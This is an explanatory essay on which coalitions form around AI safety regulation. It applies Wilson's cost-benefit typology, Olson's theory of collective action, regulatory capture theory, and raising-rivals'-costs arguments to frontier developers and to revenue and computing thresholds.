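# Which coalitions form around AI regulation when costs and benefits fall unevenly

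## Wilson's four kinds of politics and Olson's theory of groups

Most government rules help some people at the expense of others, and the two groups are rarely the same size. A tariff on steel earns a few steelmakers a lot of money and costs every car buyer a little. A limit on air pollution does the reverse, imposing large costs on a few polluters and giving a small benefit to everyone who breathes the air. Political scientists call a cost or benefit *concentrated* when it falls on a few people or firms, each with enough at stake to act on it, and *diffuse* when it falls on so many people that each has little reason to act, however large the total. Much of the thinking about how this difference affects politics comes from two American scholars. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson asked which groups manage to organise, and in the 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson began sorting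 policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence because some of the most disputed AI laws resemble the pollution limit. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models; laws often identify these companies by how much computing power they use. A *frontier safety rule* is a legal duty on those companies to assess, disclose, audit or limit severe risks from their models. The duty falls on a few companies, and if the rule works, everyone is safer. A second dispute, in the United States, is over which level of government may write the rules. *Preemption* means federal law overriding state law. Under *floor preemption*, federal law sets a minimum, and stricter state laws remain in force.

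A rule can fail even when it is worth far more to the public than it costs an industry. *Special Interest Politics*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, gives the example of an air pollution rule that would cost ten large companies $8 million each, or $80 million in total, and bring Americans an average benefit of $10 each. For some 330 million people, that is about $3.3 billion, roughly forty times the cost. Yet each company will lobby hard to save its $8 million, while hardly anyone will write a letter for $10. A legislator who judges public opinion by who turns up at the hearing will therefore conclude that most people oppose the rule.

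### Wilson's table

Wilson developed his scheme while disagreeing with another political scientist, Theodore Lowi, who had proposed that the kind of policy determines the kind of politics around it. Lowi classified policies by how the government coerces people. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) recounts Wilson's objections that Lowi's categories overlapped and that the predictions often failed. Lowi expected regulation to produce bargaining among organised groups, but Congress had passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson kept Lowi's basic idea but replaced the types of coercion with two simpler questions, whether the costs are concentrated or diffuse and whether the benefits are.

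Wilson first set out the scheme in the final chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in the conclusion to *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of nine regulatory programmes. According to Contemporary Thinkers' web page on the 1980 book, he had sent students to study government agencies to test economic theories he thought misguided, especially the theory of *regulatory capture*. Capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman wrote the best-known accounts of why it happens. Wilson did not replace the theory with another general one. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, the lawyer DeLong (1982) quotes him as saying that a single explanation of regulatory politics is about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

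What he offered was a table with four names in it.

| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse costs | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) | Client politics (river and harbour works) |
| Concentrated costs | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety laws) | Interest-group politics (labour law) |

*Client politics* arises when a few people gain a lot and everyone else pays a little. River and harbour works are the stock example, used in the Stanford teaching slide *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. A port gets its channel dredged, and taxpayers across the country each pay too little to notice. The beneficiaries and the officials who look after them form a coalition, and nobody organises against it. In Gustavsson's summary of Wilson's work on business regulation, the favoured industry tries to keep competitors out, acquires strong influence over the agency in charge,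 and stays as inconspicuous as it can, because publicity might provoke the people who pay into organising. If a controversy breaks out, the industry defends its protection as a way to ensure safety or prevent fraud.

In *interest-group politics*, both the costs and the benefits are concentrated, so organised groups face each other. For example, labour unions and employers fight over what counts as an unfair labour practice, and two companies fight over one television licence. Each side looks for allies and goes to court when it loses elsewhere. Wilson expected the resulting law to look like a contract that lists each party's rights and obligations, and both parties to keep trying to renegotiate it, since neither can dominate it permanently.

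Frontier safety rules, at first sight, belong under *entrepreneurial politics*, where a few bear the costs and everyone benefits. The beneficiaries are not organised, so a *policy entrepreneur*, who may be a politician, official or campaigner, has to act for them. The entrepreneur, some legislators and, for as long as its attention lasts, the public form a loose coalition against the industry. Gustavsson reports that Wilson expected legislators in such campaigns to have much to gain and little to lose by drawing attention to the problem. Wilson also expected their proposals usually to single out an evil, personified if possible in a corporation or an industry. The sponsors would have little reason to compromise with the industry, because the bill would then lose the moral appeal that attracts support. Wilson saw that, as a result, the needs of the campaign may shape the law as much as any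 analysis of the problem does.

In the remaining kind, *majoritarian politics*, costs and benefits are both diffuse. Nearly everyone pays into Social Security, for example, and may draw on it. No small group has a special reason to fight for or against such a programme, so the sides tend to follow party and belief. Wilson left this type out of his study of business regulation. This prediction comes from Gustavsson, who compared the outcome to insurance and saw little cause for conflict beyond ideological differences over the proper scope of government.

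The costs and benefits in this table are the ones people perceive, and Wilson counted intangible benefits such as prestige as well as money. An industry that wrongly expects ruin will fight as hard as one that is right about it, and a public that has never heard of a danger will not press for protection. This makes the scheme realistic, but it also means that a single law can count as entrepreneurial or client politics, depending on the baseline. Gustavsson's example is a Swedish proposal to cut the marginal tax rate for one income bracket from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with having no income tax, the new rate still takes from the few and gives to the many, but compared with the previous year's rate, it favours the few at everyone else's expense. The Swedes who argued about it saw it the second way. The legal scholar Peter Schuck pointed out that quite often nobody knows how the costs and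 benefits will fall, a difficulty DeLong thought crucial. With a technology as new as AI, this is true more often than not.

Wilson partly answered the question of baselines. He distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an old one, and argued that organised groups can rarely cause the large shifts of opinion that new policies need. The table therefore works best as a description of how the participants in a particular fight see their stakes at the time. It helps predict who will side with whom, but is not enough to predict who will win.

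### Olson's theory of groups

Wilson's scheme assumes that a few people with large stakes will organise and many people with small stakes will not. The classic argument for this comes from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson held that every member of a large group may want the same thing, agree on how to get it, stand to gain from it, and still rationally do nothing. Economists, political scientists and Marxists before him had mostly taken for granted that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a private interest.

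His argument concerns *collective goods*, meaning goods that a group cannot withhold from any of its members once they exist. A tariff is a collective good for the firms in the protected industry, and so is the defeat of a bill they dislike. Call the value of the good to the whole group V and its total cost C. One member receives some fraction F of the group's benefit, so that member's own gain is FV. A member who buys the good alone pays all of C and comes out ahead only if

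FV > C, or, as Olson wrote it, F > C/V.

Even a large V may not be enough if F is tiny. In a group of n equal members, F is 1/n, so the condition becomes V > nC. Before any one member will buy the good, it must be worth more to the group than five times its cost if there are five members, and more than a hundred million times its cost if there are a hundred million.

By the same reasoning, a lone buyer stops at the amount T of the good where F(dV/dT) = dC/dT, that is, where the buyer's own share of the next unit's benefit just covers that unit's cost. The best amount for the group as a whole is larger, at the point where dV/dT = dC/dT. A member with a quarter of the benefit will stop once another dollar of spending brings the group less than four dollars. Even small groups therefore tend to buy too little. The burden also falls unevenly, because once the member with the largest share has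 bought as much as it wants, the others get that amount free and see no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The small members are *free riders*, people who enjoy a shared benefit without helping to pay for it.

From this Olson drew his three types of group. A *privileged* group has at least one member whose share is large enough to make it worth paying the whole cost alone. He presumed that such a group would get its collective good, perhaps without any organisation. An *intermediate* group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice whether each of them is contributing. They may strike a bargain or hold out against one another until nothing gets done, and they can't get the good without some coordination. In a *latent* group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, so nobody reacts if that person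 gives nothing, and as a result nobody contributes.

Size works against a latent group in three ways that add up. As the group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to bear the cost for everyone, and finding people, reaching an agreement and running an office cost more. Olson argued that unselfishness does not help much if members are still rational. A farmer who cares deeply about other farmers will not cut his own output to raise the price of wheat, because his sacrifice would not move the price. Olson compared such a sacrifice to holding back a flood with a pail.

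Large organisations still exist, and Olson spent most of his book explaining why. He argued that they rely on *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that individuals receive depending on whether they contribute. Unions relied on compulsory membership, which he traced back to their earliest days. The American Medical Association had its technical journals and conventions, and some subtler forms of coercion. The American Legion gave its members clubs and group insurance, whereas any bonus it won from Congress went to every veteran, member or not. Olson called the political power of such organisations a by-product of their other activities.

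Single industries seldom need this help. Of 1,247 organisations in an official index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Among 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Olson thought their small size was the main reason particular industries so often win tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers. He did not extend the claim to business in general, because all the firms in a country together make up a latent group. He noted that the National Association of Manufacturers, which got about half its money from some 5 per cent of its members, had repeatedly failed to stop measures it opposed. A single industry is also much less powerful on questions that divide the whole nation, where it faces other organised groups.

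### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a legislature is considering a safety rule for AI companies. The rule would cost five developers $200 million each and be worth $30 to each of 100 million households. Whichever side paid for a $50 million campaign would win.

| | Five developers | 100 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning to the whole group (V) | $1 billion | $3 billion |
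| One member's fraction (F) | 1/5 | 1/100,000,000 |
| One member's gain from winning (FV) | $200 million | $30 |
| Cost of the campaign (C) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Would one member pay alone? | Yes | No |

The households have three times as much at stake as the developers, and the rule would leave the country $2 billion better off. In Olson's terms, the developers are a privileged group, because any one of them would fund a campaign by itself and still keep $150 million of its saving. Fifty cents from each household would also pay for a campaign, but the households are a latent group, since none would spend $50 million to get $30.

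A household has little financial reason to pay for even part of the campaign. Suppose $50 million raises a side's chance of winning by fifty percentage points, and every dollar counts equally. Each dollar a developer contributes then returns $2 to that developer on average, while each dollar a household contributes returns $0.0000003 to that household.

The result depends on the cost of the campaign and the number of firms. If the campaign cost $300 million, no developer would pay for it alone, but five contributions of $60 million would still leave each developer $140 million better off. The developers would then be an intermediate group and would have to reach an agreement. If the same $1 billion cost fell on ten thousand small firms at $100,000 each, the industry would be nearly as helpless as the households, unless it already had a trade association funded by selling its members something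 else. The example also assumes that all five companies want the rule defeated. Olson observed that firms want each other's help in lobbying even though they would rather not compete with each other in the market. A developer that expected the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself might well prefer to see it pass.

### Objections to Olson

The most common objection is that many large groups do organise, often for reasons that have little to do with journals or insurance. Olson's reply was to look for the selective incentive in each case. He accepted that if the National Farmers Organization ever got farmers to withhold crops from the market without violence or some other selective incentive, that would tend to refute his theory. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver made a more technical criticism in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). For some goods, each contribution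 makes the next one more productive, so a few early contributors can set off a wider movement. Many other goods cost the same however many people benefit, so a larger group is more likely to include someone who cares enough, or is rich enough, to pay. Olson had allowed for part of this. He expected groups with very unequal members to do better than groups of equals, and he conceded in a footnote that a single member might provide a large group with a minute amount of a very cheap good, though he thought such cases too rare to matter. How rare they are is an empirical question, and one wealthy donor can change the answer for a given cause. Moral motives are harder for his theory to explain. He argued that guilt works as a selective incentive, since it troubles only those who fail to contribute, but he declined to explain any actual group that way, because nobody can observe motives and a theory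 that counts every motive as an incentive can never be wrong. He also granted that the theory is insufficient for philanthropic lobbies, whose members campaign on behalf of someone else. This is a large concession for AI, since people who campaign against catastrophic risks are often acting for the public at large.

### Where the two theories part

Olson and Wilson both look at each person's or firm's stake rather than the total, and both expect a concentrated interest to be active in almost any fight that concerns it. But they asked different questions. *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, points out that Olson mainly asked how groups get prospective members to pay at all. Wilson asked what kind of fight follows, and he included the entrepreneurial type because unorganised people sometimes win.

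In a review of Olson's book, the economist Richard Wagner argued that politicians seeking votes may pass laws for consumers or farm labourers who have no lobby. In a 1971 appendix, Olson called this "certainly correct" and compatible with what he had written, but added that it matters a good deal whether a group has an organisation. The appendix also discusses political entrepreneurs, but they differ somewhat from Wilson's. Olson's entrepreneur can broker a bargain in a small group, but in a large one he has to invent a selective incentive to get people to contribute. Wilson's entrepreneur can do without contributions, but he needs attention, some votes, and legislators who see an advantage in taking up the cause.

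Olson's inequality does not by itself show that industry will win, because households can vote. A household will not pay for a lobby, but voting takes so little effort that, as Olson noted, many people do not bother to weigh it. A latent group that cannot raise fifty cents per member may still vote a senator out of office, but only if its members have heard of the issue and care about it on election day. Most regulatory questions meet neither condition.

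The two theories therefore suggest different timing for a fight over frontier safety rules. Olson's suggests that any developer that expects to lose money will lobby steadily and with ample funding, in every session and on every draft, whether or not the public is watching. Wilson's suggests that little will happen for long periods, until a dramatic event or an unusually able leader changes what people think the government should do and a law passes suddenly. Public attention fades after the law passes, but the companies remain involved when amendments are considered.

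## The view that the AI industry will block or weaken safety rules

One school of thought expects AI developers to defeat most frontier safety rules through the steady lobbying that Olson described, and expects any rules that pass to be weak or late. Proponents argue that the costs of a frontier safety rule fall on a handful of rich companies, which by Olson's reasoning should have little trouble organising. Politicians need money, expert advice and votes to stay in office. The developers can help with these, while most of the people a rule would protect have never heard of the bill. A legislator therefore risks little by siding with the developers and would make a well-funded enemy by opposing them.

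AI developers can block or weaken a bill without bribing anyone or winning over the public. In the United States, a bill usually has to get through committees, two chambers and an executive with a veto, so its opponents need to win at only one of these stages. If they can't block it, they can ask for a higher threshold, a narrower definition or another year of study.

### What politicians get in return

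The claim that organised companies will get help from politicians needs the most support. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), tried to support it by treating regulation as something industries buy. The state can force people to pay for things or stop them from doing things, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Political parties are the sellers, and in return the industry gives them votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire their regulation and that it operates "primarily" for their benefit.

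Voters let this happen because they have little reason to find out about it. Oil import quotas were then costing Americans $5 billion or more a year, and Stigler thought an informed public would have rejected them in a direct vote. But people vote every few years on packages of policies, and learning about any one policy is rarely worth their time. If a legislator refused favours to ten large industries, all ten would campaign for a more compliant successor. The people whom those favours would have slightly harmed would not be grateful enough to keep the legislator in office.

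Stigler wrote mainly about favours that industries seek. He thought the same theory explained burdens, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he called them exceptional. Applying his argument to AI requires also assuming that an industry able to acquire rules that help it can stop rules that hurt it.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. In one test, he compared American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances, so trucks threatened them less. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result is consistent with organised interests competing over the rules, but the truckers were the regulated industry, and in some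 states they lost to the railways. Stigler also tested when states began to license various occupations, and admitted that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists his claim about what happens "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses. Readers have since come to associate the article with regulatory capture in general, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler never used that phrase in it.

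Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into equations and reached a milder conclusion. He assumed a regulator who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

N is the number of potential voters, n is the number who gain from the regulation, f is the probability that a gainer supports the regulator, and h is the probability that a loser opposes the regulator. f rises with what each gainer receives, minus the group's spending on organising and campaigning, and h rises with what each loser pays. Peltzman assumed that each further dollar given to the gainers buys less support than the one before, while each further increase in the burden on the losers provokes more opposition. The regulator therefore stops when the next dollar transferred would lose as many votes as it won, even though the gainers could still have taken more.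 In an industry with regulated prices, the price ends up between the competitive level and the monopoly level. The producers would get the full monopoly price only if consumers did not react at all to the last increase.

Peltzman's model suggests that an AI safety rule would be stricter than developers want and looser than a fully informed public would choose. The industry would block a rule completely only if hardly any voter would punish a legislator for doing nothing. Peltzman did not try to work out how the two sides would divide the gains, so we cannot use his model to judge how close AI is to that case.

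Peltzman also found that politicians gain more from regulating an industry when demand grows or costs fall, because there is more wealth to redistribute. This poses a problem for the view that the AI industry will block regulation. He noted that new regulation often came to fast-growing industries, such as electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He also expected regulation to favour consumers more in booms and producers more in depressions. If this pattern holds for AI, the industry's growth will attract regulation, even though it will also give companies more money for lobbying.

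### A race between learning and power

In *Regulating AI*, Stanford political economist Callander (2025) draws the opposite lesson from growth. A government could impose the best rules on a familiar technology before the industry became powerful, but it does not yet know the best rules for a new one and learns about many of the harms only as people use it. That use makes the industry grow, and growth gives it political power. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them, so waiting for better evidence carries a risk even when the evidence is worth having.

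Callander argues that market power turns into political power only so far as it helps an industry deliver votes, directly or indirectly. He names four things that determine how many:

- *Numbers*: how many voters work in the industry or in the businesses that supply and depend on it.
- *Message*: how much sympathy the public has for the industry.
- *Money*: what the industry can spend.
- *Coverage*: where its votes are, given the electoral rules.

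Frontier developers have plenty of money, but they employ few people directly, mostly in a few cities. They therefore look weaker on numbers and coverage unless they can speak for chipmakers, builders of data centres and the many businesses that use their models. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which has modest numbers but became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

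Callander adds that politics can lock the whole industry into whatever approach came first. The first companies in the market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later entrants know this, so they copy the leaders' methods because the leaders might get different ones banned. Other causes of lock-in bring some benefit, such as the skill that companies gain from long practice with one method, but Callander sees none here.

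Callander's remedies try to keep market power from becoming political power. A legislature could give AI to an independent agency, which a simple majority cannot easily overrule. It could create a new agency or assign AI to an existing one before companies can seek out the friendliest. He asks how finance would look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of afterwards. He acknowledges that a single agency also gives companies a single target to capture, so its staffing and powers matter. The government could also separate the parts of the industry that have the most money from the parts with many jobs and a popular message. The best outcome would be an industry that competes in politics as well as in the market, because rival companies would reveal what they know about the technology when they lobby. His own work with Li, which he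 cites, casts doubt on this, because it found that more competition in the market makes it harder for policymakers to get companies to disclose what they know about harms.

The chapter is a short verbal argument, and Callander calls part of it speculation. The chapter does not estimate how fast either side is moving. A sudden accident could teach policymakers a great deal in a week, and the industry might lose public sympathy at the same time.

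### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not invite anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most, and six came up most often.

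| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China; offering companies' own safety policies as the model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power for university researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising favourable uses |
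| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to "builders" and wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel. Much of the influence listed in the table occurs before anyone drafts a bill, and affects which dangers and remedies legislators consider. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than the other side. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

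Most of the interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Yet most also thought that American policy on general-purpose AI did not reflect capture at the time. That view is hard to interpret because the United States had no rules on general-purpose AI in force, which could have been the result of lobbying or just of the subject being new. The sample was also small and not random, and the counts show how often people mentioned a channel of influence, not how often it changed a law.

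### Does the public have any influence?

Statistical evidence on influence covers a much wider set of issues. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among Americans at the 50th and 90th income percentiles. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side, giving half weight to those with only mild positions, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

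Each of the three kinds of support predicted change when tested separately. When all three were tested together, the middle-income effect almost disappeared, its coefficient falling from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent (0.76) and interest groups (0.56) stayed large. With the preferences of the affluent and interest groups held neutral, a change had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The chance was 16 per cent when five powerful groups strongly opposed a change and none favoured it, and 47 per cent when groups were strongly favourable. Business groups' positions were slightly negatively correlated with what average citizens wanted.

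Gilens and Page called their test tentative, and their three measures together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Later critics mostly attacked the comparison between income groups. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group influences policy. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens, 2015) replied that ordinary people who win only because richer people agree with them have no real influence. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the same 1,779 cases and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. In the 185 disagreements, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. But the government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26 per cent of those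 that only the middle-income group favoured.

In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that this filter can produce Simpson's paradox, as four invented sets of proposals illustrate. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern present in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

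| Who is keener | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The affluent | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| The poor | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The poor | 80% | 60% | 30% |

In both the top two rows and the bottom two, adoption is ten points higher when either group's support is 40 points higher. The government is equally responsive to both groups. But a straight line fitted to all four rows is flat for the poor, while for the affluent it rises by 16 points of adoption for every 40 points of support.

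The example does not explain why proposals do better overall when the affluent favor them more. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), and suggested that this pattern was close to what most people had understood all along. Enns doubted that it showed an advantage for the affluent, because lawmakers do not have the data to compare support across income groups. They agreed that influence probably rises steeply among the very rich, whom these surveys cannot identify.

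For AI, the finding about interest groups matters more than the one about income. Enns reports that policy follows general public opinion even after he accounts for the positions of business and mass-membership groups. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that public opinion has no effect, though organised opposition may well lower a bill's chances. All of these cases concern questions that pollsters chose to ask. Details such as the wording of an audit requirement rarely get that much attention, and companies may have more influence over them.

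### When an industry loses

Industries do sometimes lose badly, as carmakers did in Congress in the 1960s. People who expect industry to prevail usually reply that the contest continues after a law passes. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, summarised an account that many economists gave after Stigler's early work, in which the public demands regulation and gets it, and then the industry asserts its influence over the new agency's routine work. Few voters follow that work, but companies are present whenever the agency defines terms, grants exemptions or decides whom to investigate. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected more government staff to move to AI companies once rules exist, because companies that must follow the rules would value the people who wrote them. Another expert recalled that regulators had not enforced some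 older laws against technology companies for as long as ten years.

Industries do block or weaken safety rules, but Peltzman also gave a counterexample. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, made them maintain excess capacity for the benefit of a few shippers. He described this as a huge tax on the railways' owners. The policy was integral to the agency's history, so an industry can keep losing long after the public has lost interest.

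The reply also risks making the theory impossible to refute, since any industry defeat can be explained as a victory that hasn't happened yet. The theory is testable only if its predictions are stated in advance. For AI, it implies that most frontier safety bills will fail, and that those that pass will lose their costliest parts, such as liability or a power to stop a release, before they lose duties to publish documents. It also implies that regulators will then get small budgets and impose few penalties, and that amendments will loosen the rules. If Callander is right, all of these problems should get worse as the industry grows.

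Failed bills are weak evidence for this view, because most proposed changes fail anyway. In Gilens and Page's data, the chance of adoption was only about 30 per cent even when interest groups were evenly balanced. The evidence would be stronger if bills that developers opposed failed much more often than similar bills they ignored, or if the same provisions kept disappearing after companies objected to them. The strongest evidence against the view would be a law that imposed large costs on the leading developers despite their united opposition, and that regulators still fully enforced five years later.

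## The view that safety rules would serve the largest developers

A developer that expects a safety rule to hurt its rivals more than itself has a reason to support the rule or even ask for it. The argument that industry blocks safety rules misses this because it assumes that developers all want the same outcome. People who think safety rules would serve the largest developers expect frontier safety rules to pass when some large developers stand to gain, and expect the details to suit those developers. In Wilson's terms, a law that looks like entrepreneurial politics would really be client politics. Customers would face higher prices and fewer new companies, and the largest developers would collect a *rent*, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay.

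### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this idea its best-known form. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, and he expected companies to fight the costly ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that industry representatives did not always oppose such rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He compared them to the supporters of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors one day a week.

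In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that a politician needs both groups because neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone. The Baptists supply a public argument that voters can feel good about, while the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on political support. After the law passes, the Baptists also watch for violations, which protects the bootleggers' market.

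The two groups agree on less than they seem to. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. Yandle therefore looked for the bootleggers' influence in the details of a law. His best example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. Yandle listed other signs of such a coalition, including rules that specify a technology instead of a result, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever already exists. In an AI law, similar signs might include an exemption for models already on sale or a required safety technique that one developer already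 uses.

### Raising rivals' costs

Yandle's story doesn't explain when a company gains from a rule that it must also obey. Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out the conditions in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors close, in return for uncertain profits later. Raising a rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival survives, because the rival then produces less and the market price goes up. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

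Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm's profit is

p·x − C(x, a), where x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here p is the price, x is the dominant firm's output, C is its total cost, and a is the strength of the measure that raises costs. D is the amount customers want at that price, and S is the amount the small firms supply. A stronger measure reduces S, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the measure raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

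Suppose a rule adds $3 to the cost of each unit small firms make, and the price rises by $2 as a result. If the rule adds 50 cents to the dominant firm's average cost, that firm earns $1.50 more on each unit. If it adds $2.50, the firm earns 50 cents less on each unit and should oppose the rule. The strategy also fails if customers have a good substitute, because then the price can't rise. Foreign or freely downloadable AI models could be that substitute, unless the rule covers them too.

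Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory concerned variable costs, which grow with output. Many costs of a frontier safety rule would be fixed. A developer has to write a safety policy and pay an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost does not make a rival's next sale more expensive, so it helps a large company mainly by driving rivals out of the market or discouraging new ones from entering.

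### How a threshold changes the result

Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million, which may well have to close.

The larger company still has to pay its own $20 million for the rule, so it gains only if it wins enough new business. If one small rival closes and half of its sales, or $50 million, go to the larger company, the larger company gains only if its profit margin on those sales is above 40 per cent. If ten such rivals close, a margin above 4 per cent is enough. The incentive therefore depends on how many competitors the rule would remove, as well as on the difference in size.

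Legislators can change these figures by exempting some companies. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue under four versions of the rule, assuming all three companies train models above the computing threshold.

| Who must comply | $50 billion in revenue | $600 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 0.04% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Revenue above $500 million | 0.04% | 3.3% | 0 |
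| Training above a computing threshold | 0.04% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Both thresholds | 0.04% | 3.3% | 0 |

With a revenue threshold, the largest company pays $20 million and the smallest rival stays in business. This removes most of the benefit to the largest company, though a mid-sized competitor still bears a heavier burden relative to its size. A computing threshold alone spares companies that train small models, but not a start-up that raises money to train a large one.

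A company earning just under the $500 million threshold would owe $20 million as soon as it grew a little. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) cites studies that find unusually many small firms just below the size at which they would lose regulatory relief. If the same happened in AI, the largest developers would face fewer growing competitors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the frontier moves so quickly that a fixed threshold for models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

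California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies, uses both a revenue threshold and a computing threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the sponsors answered opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have imposed the kind of fixed cost that worries small firms.

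### Do large companies really support stricter rules?

Some safety rules do serve the largest companies in an industry. In 2009, when Congress was considering federal regulation of tobacco products, the market leader Philip Morris supported the bill and smaller cigarette makers fought it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand.

Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, asked whether this happens across the economy. In their model, a rule raises every firm's costs, the least productive firms close, and the survivors take over their customers. Large firms favour stricter rules when the rules mainly raise fixed costs. If a rule raises only the cost of each unit, firms of every size oppose it. This result differs from Salop and Scheffman's because Macedoni and Weinberger assumed that a rule raises unit costs equally for all firms,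 whereas Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm gains because its rivals' unit costs rise by more than its own.

They tested the model on the lobbying reports that American companies must file. These reports often name a bill without giving the company's position, so they classified a sample by hand and trained an algorithm to classify the rest, with 86 to 87 per cent accuracy. They write in ProMarket that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the probability of supporting a stricter rule by 12 percentage points. The link between sales and support is stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs are mostly fixed. It remained when they accounted for three other reasons a large firm might support regulation: shaping the rules, advertising its quality and improving its reputation.

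That is good evidence that size affects lobbying, but its application to AI is limited in two ways. The researchers matched the reports to financial data on publicly traded companies, so even the small firms in the sample are much more established than a start-up. They also found that, among firms of similar size, those with heavy debts and specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation. Frontier developers are hard to classify this way because their software is easy to adapt but their data centres are expensive.

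Large firms may also support a rule without getting it. *Industry Size and Regulation*, a study of American states published by the Mercatus Center, found no statistically significant correlation between the number of restrictions on an industry and either its average firm size or the share of workers at its largest firms. If large firms regularly obtained rules to suppress competition, concentrated industries should have more restrictions. But counting restrictions doesn't show who benefits from each one, so this method could miss a few rules that are valuable to large firms.

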